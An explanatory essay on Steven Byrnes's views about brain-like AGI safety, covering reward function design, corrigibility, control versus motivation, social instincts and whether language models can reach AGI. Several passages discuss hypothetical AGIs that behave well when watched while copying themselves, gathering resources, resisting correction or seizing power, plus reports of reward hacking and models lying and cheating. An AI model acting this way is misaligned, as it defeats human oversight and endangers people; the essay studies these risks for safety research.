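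Byrnes also rejects the opposite view, that a powerful AGI must care only about consequences. People want things for the future, but they also care about keeping their word now, and societies of such people invented language, science and the world economy. He thinks a brain-like AGI could have a similar mixture of preferences, though nobody knows how to produce it. On this view, instrumental convergence gives an AGI a reason to seize power, but other motives could outweigh it.

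The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about such motives. In *How Human-like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?*, he argues that they need not resemble human ones, but only have to produce safe behavior when the AI actually gets a chance to go rogue. He admits that this leaves some standard worries unanswered, including that an AI with long-term goals might find a way to go rogue that its other motives happen to permit.

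William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley suggest making AIs averse to risk instead. An AI that strongly prefers a modest, certain gain to a gamble might accept payment for its work rather than attempt a takeover that could fail. When a reader raised this idea with Byrnes in 2026, he answered that such an offer works only while people control what the AI can get. An AGI running on a hundred servers, with a hundred sources of income, could take what it wanted at little risk. Keeping the AGI confined would allow the offer to keep working, but developers would give up most of the money they hoped to make from AGIs that act on their own.

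### When debugging stops working

Reward functions easily go wrong, but Byrnes says reinforcement learning still works because programmers train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change something and try again. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent collected points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the course. Its programmers could then reward it for passing waypoints, or remove the targets it was circling to hit.

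This method works only if the agent does not interfere with it. An AGI that plans well would treat a programmer who might change its goals as one more obstacle to plan around. It might behave well whenever people were watching, but also gather resources and copy itself to computers they did not control. Programmers could then infer much less about its motives from good behavior in tests. Until that point, Byrnes expects the method to keep producing impressive and profitable systems, even if nobody makes progress on alignment.

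Programmers could try to make an AGI corrigible, meaning that it wants people to stay informed, in control and able to switch it off. If they did this while it was still too weak to resist, they could keep correcting its other motives later. Byrnes thinks corrigibility is probably the right thing to aim for, but he is frightened by the period in which the AGI becomes competent. At first its motives are random, and people are safe only because it is incompetent. Once it is competent, their safety depends on its willingness to be corrected, and nobody knows how to ensure that it becomes willing before it is able to resist.

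Another hope is that weaker systems will try to escape and fail, which would warn people. Byrnes replies that people seldom launch a coup until they are fairly confident of winning. But many coups have failed, so the comparison supports his argument less than he suggests. A clumsy early attempt seems quite possible, but it would help only if developers recognized it and stopped, rather than training the AGI until the visible problem went away.

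### Shaping motives and limiting options

In the chapter of the episode that the Future of Life Institute titled "Controlled AGI versus Social-instinct AGI", Byrnes mostly discusses a different distinction, which he takes from Carlsmith, between motivation control and option control. Motivation control means building an AGI that doesn't want to cause harm. Option control means leaving it no way to cause harm even if it wants to, for example by cutting it off from the internet or making it bad at planning. Byrnes regards option control as an extra layer of protection, not a plan in itself.

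Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI, as Byrnes defines them in *Two Paths Forward*, are both kinds of motivation control. To build a controlled AGI, which need not be confined, designers choose a specific goal, such as doing whatever a supervisor asks, and instill it using rewards, interpretability or other methods. To build a social-instinct AGI, designers would work out the innate drives behind human kindness and morality, edit them and install them. They would not know exactly what goals the AGI would end up with, so their confidence would have to come from understanding the process that produced those goals.

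Byrnes recommends working on both controlled AGI and AGI with human-like social instincts. Designers might give a task-focused AGI some social instincts as a safeguard, or use interpretability to debug an AGI with human-like drives. He is somewhat more optimistic about social instincts because humans show that such drives can produce decent behavior, while there is no example in nature of a controlled AGI.

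### Problems with copying human social instincts

Designers would presumably want an AGI to have compassion and fairness without spite and teenage rebellion. On the podcast, Byrnes worried that a single innate drive might underlie a sense of justice, norm-following, jealousy and status-seeking, making it impossible to keep only the good ones. By January 2026, he thought that compassion for friends and pleasure in an enemy's misfortune came from separate circuits. Programmers could then strengthen one circuit and weaken the other, though he expected side effects and thought other drives might be impossible to separate.

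Byrnes relates approval reward to AI alignment in *6 Reasons Why "Alignment-Is-Hard" Discourse Seems Alien* (2025). The wish to be well thought of can lead to pride in honesty, but also to flattery. A sufficiently powerful AGI could get more approval by brainwashing people into adoring it than by deserving their admiration. In a comment on the same post, Byrnes said he hoped he had not implied that approval reward was definitely a great plan.

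Sympathy alone would not be safe either. Byrnes wrote in July 2026 that an AGI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin drips. He hopes that approval reward would counteract this by giving the AGI something like pride in respecting what people want. The two drives would need the right balance, and he doesn't know what it is.

An AGI's sympathy might also go to the wrong beings. Docker suggested that AGIs could grow up quickly by interacting with one another. Byrnes replied that they might then feel warmth toward other AGIs and none toward people, or regard the real world as fake after a childhood in virtual reality. Overly broad sympathy would be a problem too, if the AGI spent resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Programmers could imitate the brain's inborn detectors for faces and voices, but these would not settle every unclear case.

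Designers could not assume that an AGI with even a good copy of human social drives would act as people do. It would probably have no human childhood, might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain, and would run on an incomplete reconstruction of the drives. Byrnes speculates that researchers might understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behavior. Designers would need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, which he describes as a textbook that nobody has written. An AGI that could copy itself might also end up as dictator of the universe, and Byrnes told Docker that he was not sure there was any human he would want in that position.

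Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, agrees with Byrnes that some of the most relevant insights for alignment will come from studying how the brain's steering system teaches the rest of the brain. If Carlsmith is right that safe motives need not be human-like, reverse-engineering the hypothalamus could be an unnecessarily slow way to find them. Byrnes partly agrees, saying in the interview that understanding human drives might not be necessary and would certainly not be sufficient. The main advantage of studying human drives is that human lives offer abundant evidence of what they do, which would not exist for an invented reward function.

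### Honesty and curiosity

Docker said he would feel much better about AI if a model honestly reported what it was thinking and planning. Byrnes shares the wish but calls it a goal rather than a plan. People speak because they want a listener to believe something, and they use the same kind of planning to explain the truth and to deceive. A brain-like AGI would communicate this way too, so making it honest would mean making it want to be honest, which is the alignment problem again.

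He has since made honesty central to the approach he dislikes least. In July 2026, he described an AGI with the temperament of a disagreeable, truth-seeking nerd, which would study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it found. He thinks an innate dislike of confusion, combined with approval reward, might grow into pride in being honest and clear, as he believes happened in his own case. He said he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse.

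Curiosity poses a different problem, because an AGI may need it to learn. Reinforcement learning agents often do better when their programmers reward them for entering new situations, and Docker had noticed his one-year-old taking risks to explore. In a powerful adult AGI, curiosity would compete with human welfare. Byrnes gives the example of an AGI so interested in the digits of pi that it covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate them. Programmers could probably switch curiosity off once the AGI was intelligent enough, without making it less capable. But they might have to find the right moment by trial and error, and if they waited too long, the AGI might already be deceiving them.

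Byrnes is more worried about ruthlessness. People who break the rules whenever they can get away with it sometimes achieve things that more scrupulous people do not. If the same is true of AGIs, competition will favor the dangerous ones, and he finds it hard to see how to avoid this.

### The research Byrnes proposes

Since 2025, Byrnes has called for a field of reward function design. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. A tiny change to the reward can completely change what an agent learns. If programmers reversed AlphaZero's rewards for winning and losing, it would become superhumanly good at losing. Researchers already have a few ideas for designing rewards, such as rewarding curiosity, adding rewards for partial progress, and inferring a person's goals from her behavior,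 but Byrnes wants dozens more. He ultimately wants a science for predicting what an AGI will try to do from its reward function and training environment, and he thinks human drives and human lives could provide data for it.

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* ends with a list of open problems. In the January 2026 revision, Byrnes gives eight research programs between three and five stars according to how enthusiastic he is about them:

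| Research program | Stars |
|---|---|
| Work out how human social instincts arise | 5 |
| Find out how an AGI should extend concepts such as "helpful" to unfamiliar cases | 5 |
| Prove anything at all about what the entries in a learned model of the world mean | 5 |
| Combine the pieces into a complete plan | 5 |
| Design reward functions (5 stars if the work is aimed at alignment) | 4 |
| Check whether his claims about neuroscience are true | 3 |
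| Build a large, open model of the world that people can read, to help interpret an AGI's | 3 |
| Build a secure, easy-to-use environment for testing AGIs | 3 |

People also face the question of how to extend concepts in ordinary life. If a religious fundamentalist believes in a false god, it is unclear whether talking him out of it would be "helpful", because doing so fits some of the word's associations but not others. An AGI would face many such cases, and Byrnes has no great ideas about how to make it resolve them in ways people would endorse.

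Byrnes gives only three stars to checking his neuroscience posts, although he says that if they are wrong, readers should throw out the rest of the series too. Independent checking seems especially valuable because so few people work on these questions. In the interview, he said he knew of nobody else systematically studying human social instincts in this framework. He estimates that alignment research unrelated to language models gets well under 1% of the roughly $150 million a year that funders spend on AGI safety.

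Byrnes told Docker that the first step is a technical plan that is "not obviously going to fail", and that nobody has one yet. Researchers could then look for the plan's weaknesses and test what they can in a secure environment. He still expects a point of no return, which he compares to the launch of a space probe, after which it is too late to fix an antenna that points the wrong way.

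## Whether AGI will be brain-like or grow out of today's language models

Byrnes warns about a kind of AI that nobody has built. If developers can reach AGI by improving today's language models, his account of reward functions may matter much less, because those models learn mostly by predicting human text. He thinks developers can't reach AGI this way, though he has rephrased the claim since the interview.

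### The claim in 2025

Byrnes said on the podcast that he was one of a group he calls "foundation model plateauists", who expect foundation models to stop improving somewhere between their April 2025 abilities and the point at which they would be very powerful and dangerous. He predicted that no foundation model, including future ones with extra software around them, would found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business unaided. He expected that to require a new kind of AI.

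One of his reasons is an analogy with the fast Fourier transform, a procedure for splitting a signal into its frequencies. For a signal of a million measurements, it takes about 20 million steps, while the obvious method takes about a trillion. People invented the procedure independently several times, and Byrnes would expect aliens to use it too. He suggests that the brain's algorithm may likewise be more or less the one right way to figure things out and get things done. He calls this a vague intuition, and it establishes only a possibility. Nobody can say exactly what intelligence computes or count the steps each method would take, as mathematicians can for the Fourier transform.

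Byrnes divides plateauists into two camps. The empirical camp finds current models unimpressive and expects developers to run out of data or computing power before that changes. The theoretical camp, which includes Byrnes, has an idea of what AGI requires and thinks the models lack some of it. He also offers one piece of empirical evidence, that models do badly when their context window (the text they can take into account at once) holds a lot of complicated material.

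He keeps the theory private, so outsiders can judge it only by its predictions. In his 2025 prediction, he didn't specify a date or how high the ceiling would be.

### What he changed in 2026

In February 2026 Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau". He said it implies that a system has stopped improving in every way, whereas even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He claimed instead that language models would never match the brain in certain respects. He also admitted that their progress would probably have surprised him if he had had to predict it. He believed the glowing reports about coding agents but had not yet installed one, so he based his view of their limits on little direct experience.

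Byrnes now says language models are limited in their ability to build new concepts on top of other new concepts. Humans have done this for tens of thousands of years without outside training data. He predicts that millions of language models, sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore, would not do the same. Most of a model's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers set during training. These normally stay fixed while people use the model, so anything new has to fit into the context window. He thinks a model might come up with an important new mathematical concept, but could not absorb it, play with it for months and then build the next one on it.

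Byrnes thinks ordinary skills depend on the same kind of learning, as when someone who packs grocery bags every day gradually gets a feel for what goes where. Byrnes also guessed that if he spent a year designing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, a coding agent would be worse at using it than he would be. Researchers could run that experiment without waiting thousands of years.

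The new version of the claim is clearer but less reassuring, because a model could fail the sealed-box test and still do enormous harm. In 2025 Byrnes expected models to stop short of being dangerous. In 2026, when his interviewer asked whether models with this limit could still take over the world, he leaned toward no, then said perhaps he should just say he didn't know.

### Can notes replace learning?

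Byrnes doubts that language models can build on new ideas by writing notes to themselves, without any change to their weights. He imagines training a model on text with every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices, removed. He predicts that if the model were then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window, it would fail to solve hard problems that the books do not answer.

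He reasons from how these models write, which is one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model processes its context through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have worked out. Someone learning linear algebra from a textbook must understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. Byrnes thinks this takes more steps than one pass through the layers allows. Because the weights don't change between tokens, he argues, the model has to start building that understanding again from nothing, and its own notes are as unintelligible to it as the textbook. A human student changes as she reads, so a page that baffled her in the first week makes sense a month later.

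One reader objected that notes do carry understanding forward. A model's last layers can work out an idea and put it into a plain sentence, which the first layers can use on the next pass. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that work well for it, and to try a different one when it gets stuck. The reader agreed that current models are bad at this, but doubted that automating AI research would require new concepts as deep as linear algebra. Nobody has run Byrnes's experiment. Training a model from scratch would be expensive, but it would test his claim far more directly than a benchmark does.

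Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* in March 2026 that imitating people would not solve the problem either. A person learns through changes in her brain over many years. A model with fixed weights would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes cautioned that this argument alone doesn't show that language models can't reach superintelligence, since developers might add continual learning in some other way.

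AI researchers disagree about how hard continual learning would be to achieve. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever later agreed. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem was probably "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

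Developers had not obviously found one by that summer. In July, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observed that the field still largely treated continual learning as a matter of managing context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that no frontier model learns by updating its weights while in use, though researchers have begun to explore ways to do so. In February 2026, for example, Sakana AI published a method that turns a document into a small change to a model's weights almost instantly. Byrnes called such ideas cool but said they did not amount to "real" continual learning. His claim would be easier to test if he said in advance what would count as real continual learning.

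### Training each model on the last one's results

Human knowledge grew across many brains, as each generation learned what it could and gave the next a better start. A reader suggested to Byrnes that language models could do the same. A million copies of one model might each gather a week of experience, and the developer could use the results to train the next model.

Byrnes replied that this amounts to a model training on its own output, which does not in itself make it smarter. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If the developer collects many of its answers and trains on all of them, the best fit to the data is still 60% and 40%, so the model learns nothing. Developers often sample in a way that favors more likely answers, and training on those samples makes the model more confident in A whether or not A is right. If they square the two probabilities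 and rescale them to add up to 100%, A makes up 69% of the new data in the first round and 84% in the second.

Someone or something therefore has to pick out the good results. Byrnes grants that a model could think and then train only on its conclusions, and that this might work a little. But he expects it would eventually make mistakes, learn them as facts and build further mistakes on them, and so get dumber. Another reader answered that the trouble comes from training on unchecked output, and that a system could run experiments or ask people to review its work. That seems right wherever good checks exist. Byrnes's argument is strongest where nobody can tell for years whether an idea was any good.

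### The Riemann hypothesis and Amodei's forecast

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

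The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. An earlier research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but Anthropic reported that the attempt, which drew on decades of human research, raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

The full proof is strong evidence against Byrnes's claim, if it means that language models can't do long, difficult work that goes beyond what people have already done. It also suggests that his remark about complicated contexts described the models of early 2025 more than a lasting limit.

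His claim about concepts is harder to judge from this result. A very long proof can still rely on familiar ideas, and mathematicians will have to study this one to find out how much of it is conceptually new. Lean also provides what Byrnes says self-training lacks. It rejects every invalid step, and once it accepts a result, a model can use that result by name without working it out again, so errors have little chance to accumulate.

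No such checker exists for a business plan. A company's founder has to make thousands of decisions that depend on one another, and may wait years to learn which were mistakes. The proof is therefore little evidence about Byrnes's original example of the billion-dollar company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligence, expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his comment in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. If Yudkowsky is right, the company example may matter less than it seemed, because language models could help to invent the kind of AI that Byrnes fears without having all of its abilities themselves.

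As Byrnes recalled on the podcast, Amodei expected autonomous AGIs to produce inventions worthy of a Nobel Prize in late 2026 or early 2027. Byrnes said people would find out quite soon whether Amodei had drunk too much Kool-Aid or knew something that others did not.

The Riemann proof came within that period, and it is at least as impressive as most work that wins a Nobel Prize. According to Yudkowsky, only a week before the proof, forecasters had expected one around 2035. Amodei therefore predicted the quality of the results much better than his critics did. The proof does not confirm the part of his prediction about autonomy, since Alpöge worked on it with Claude. By February 2026 Byrnes already thought people should be impressed by Amodei's predictions about language models, but he still rejected Amodei's image of "a country of geniuses in a data center" if it meant a population that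 could develop new fields of knowledge for a century.

### Why chatbots seem kind

Byrnes accepts that today's chatbots mostly behave well, but his explanation for this, in his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 2*, would not apply to brain-like AGI. When the next letter in the pretraining text is "a", training makes the language model more likely to output "a" in the same context. Pretraining therefore turns the model's observations directly into behavior.

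Nothing like this happens in a brain. Hearing a word teaches a person to expect a sound, but saying the word means moving the mouth and throat. People do copy one another, but only when they want to. For example, you may start to think skateboarding is cool if someone you admire takes it up, but you are less likely to try it if someone you despise does.

Most people who write kindly don't turn against their readers when circumstances change, so a language model that imitates their writing tends to stay kind. A brain-like AGI could read the same text and learn only how kind people behave and what they gain from it. It would be kind itself only if its reward function gave it a reason to be.

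This explanation works as long as models get most of their abilities from imitation. Byrnes puts the share at 99% and illustrates this with partly made-up numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. A model with random weights might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing the proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, training on ratings of its answers raises it to 1%, and further reinforcement learning raises it to 30%. Pretraining thus accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, which is 95%, not 99%. The measure also doesn't reflect how useful a model is, because one that succeeds 30% of the time is useful and one that succeeds 0.1% of the time is not.

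That last stage is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems that a computer can grade, such as mathematics questions or code with tests, and training strengthens whatever worked. Byrnes argues that this changes the weights relatively little, because even a long attempt yields only one grade. In February 2026 he cited a paper in which a pretrained model, given a thousand tries, usually found the answer that the further-trained model gave on its first. He added that researchers outside the big companies may not know the latest methods. Mathematics is also where this kind of training should do best, so the Riemann proof gives some reason to doubt that the training still contributes so little.

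Byrnes expects models to become less kind if reinforcement learning comes to matter more. After pretraining, he suggests, a model has a lot of genuine kindness, a little kindness that would turn to betrayal given the chance, and much that is grumpy or incoherent. Training on people's ratings removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behavior, but raters cannot tell the two kinds of kindness apart. Training that rewards success by any means then favors the treacherous kind. As evidence, he mentions reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models. Some of this came from faulty training tasks that rewarded cheating, which developers can fix. Byrnes does not know whether they can make models more capable without making them less kind.

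In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (June 2026), Byrnes uses this account to explain why experts talk past one another. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have thought carefully about superintelligence and conclude that it would be ruthless without a breakthrough in alignment. Researchers who carefully study language models conclude that existing methods are adequate for now and may remain so. Byrnes agrees with both groups because he thinks language models will never become superintelligent.

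He also thinks the language model researchers overlook what would follow if he were wrong. To go on learning without human data, a model would need some standard for telling good ideas from bad ones, and that standard would work like a reward function. Byrnes expects that enough training on it would dilute the kindness the model inherited from human text. So if language models stall, his argument about brain-like AGI stands, and if they succeed, he expects them to become dangerous for much the same reason. But nobody knows how much reinforcement learning it would take to wear the kindness away, or whether there is a trade-off between kindness and competence. Developers could look for the effect by testing a model repeatedly during training.

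Continual learning would also make it harder to use trusted AIs to supervise more powerful ones. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months working out a strategy for a startup. A weaker AI could not judge one of these decisions in isolation, because every decision would depend on what the stronger AI had learned during those months. The weaker AI would have to learn the same things first, which might change its own motives.

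### How much computing power would it take?

Byrnes expects that as soon as anyone can build a brain-like AGI, one or two of the graphics processors (GPUs) used in gaming computers may be enough to run it. He says a university's computers would certainly be enough. He thinks the brain does not do much computation and does it inefficiently. He expects the important advances to appear in research papers and shared code, where most people will ignore them because they do not improve language models. He compares this to inventing a heat tile for spacecraft, which does not make airplanes better.

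The size of the human brain is a good reason to think the estimate is too low. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each stored one byte, the total would be 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a high-end consumer GPU. For Byrnes's estimate to be right, nearly all of that would have to be unnecessary. He points out that some people do fine with half a brain, but that only halves the figure.

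The fast learning that Byrnes expects would also take more computing power, and the inventors would probably need still more for many failed attempts. Part of the danger he describes comes from AGIs outnumbering people. Even if one AGI fitted on a gaming computer, a million would need about a million times the hardware, so data centers would still limit how many could run at once. These are rough calculations about an algorithm that nobody has found, and they do not rule out his estimate. But they suggest that tracking data centers would be more useful than he allows.

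Byrnes said on the podcast that nobody has a plan for governing AGI that could work when it needs so little computing power. He would mildly prefer governments to know where the data centers are, and would like them to assure companies that cooperating on safety does not break antitrust law. He is not enthusiastic about campaigns to pause AI, and suspects that giant training runs may even distract people from more dangerous work. In his June 2026 essay, he calls delaying superintelligence "possible on the margin but mostly hopeless".

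He puts more effort into persuading neuroscientists and AI researchers who study brain-like algorithms to work on safety instead. He calls this a hard slog, because he is telling them that their life's work, which also pays their salaries, is exactly the wrong thing to do. He tries to win them over by stressing that safety is also a fascinating problem with plenty left to discover.

Recruiting these researchers would make sense even if brain-like AGI needed a data center. Byrnes's doubts about a pause are less secure, because they assume that large language models will play little part in creating brain-like AGI. If models like the one that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis can also help researchers find the brain's algorithm, pausing the largest training runs could delay brain-like AGI as well.
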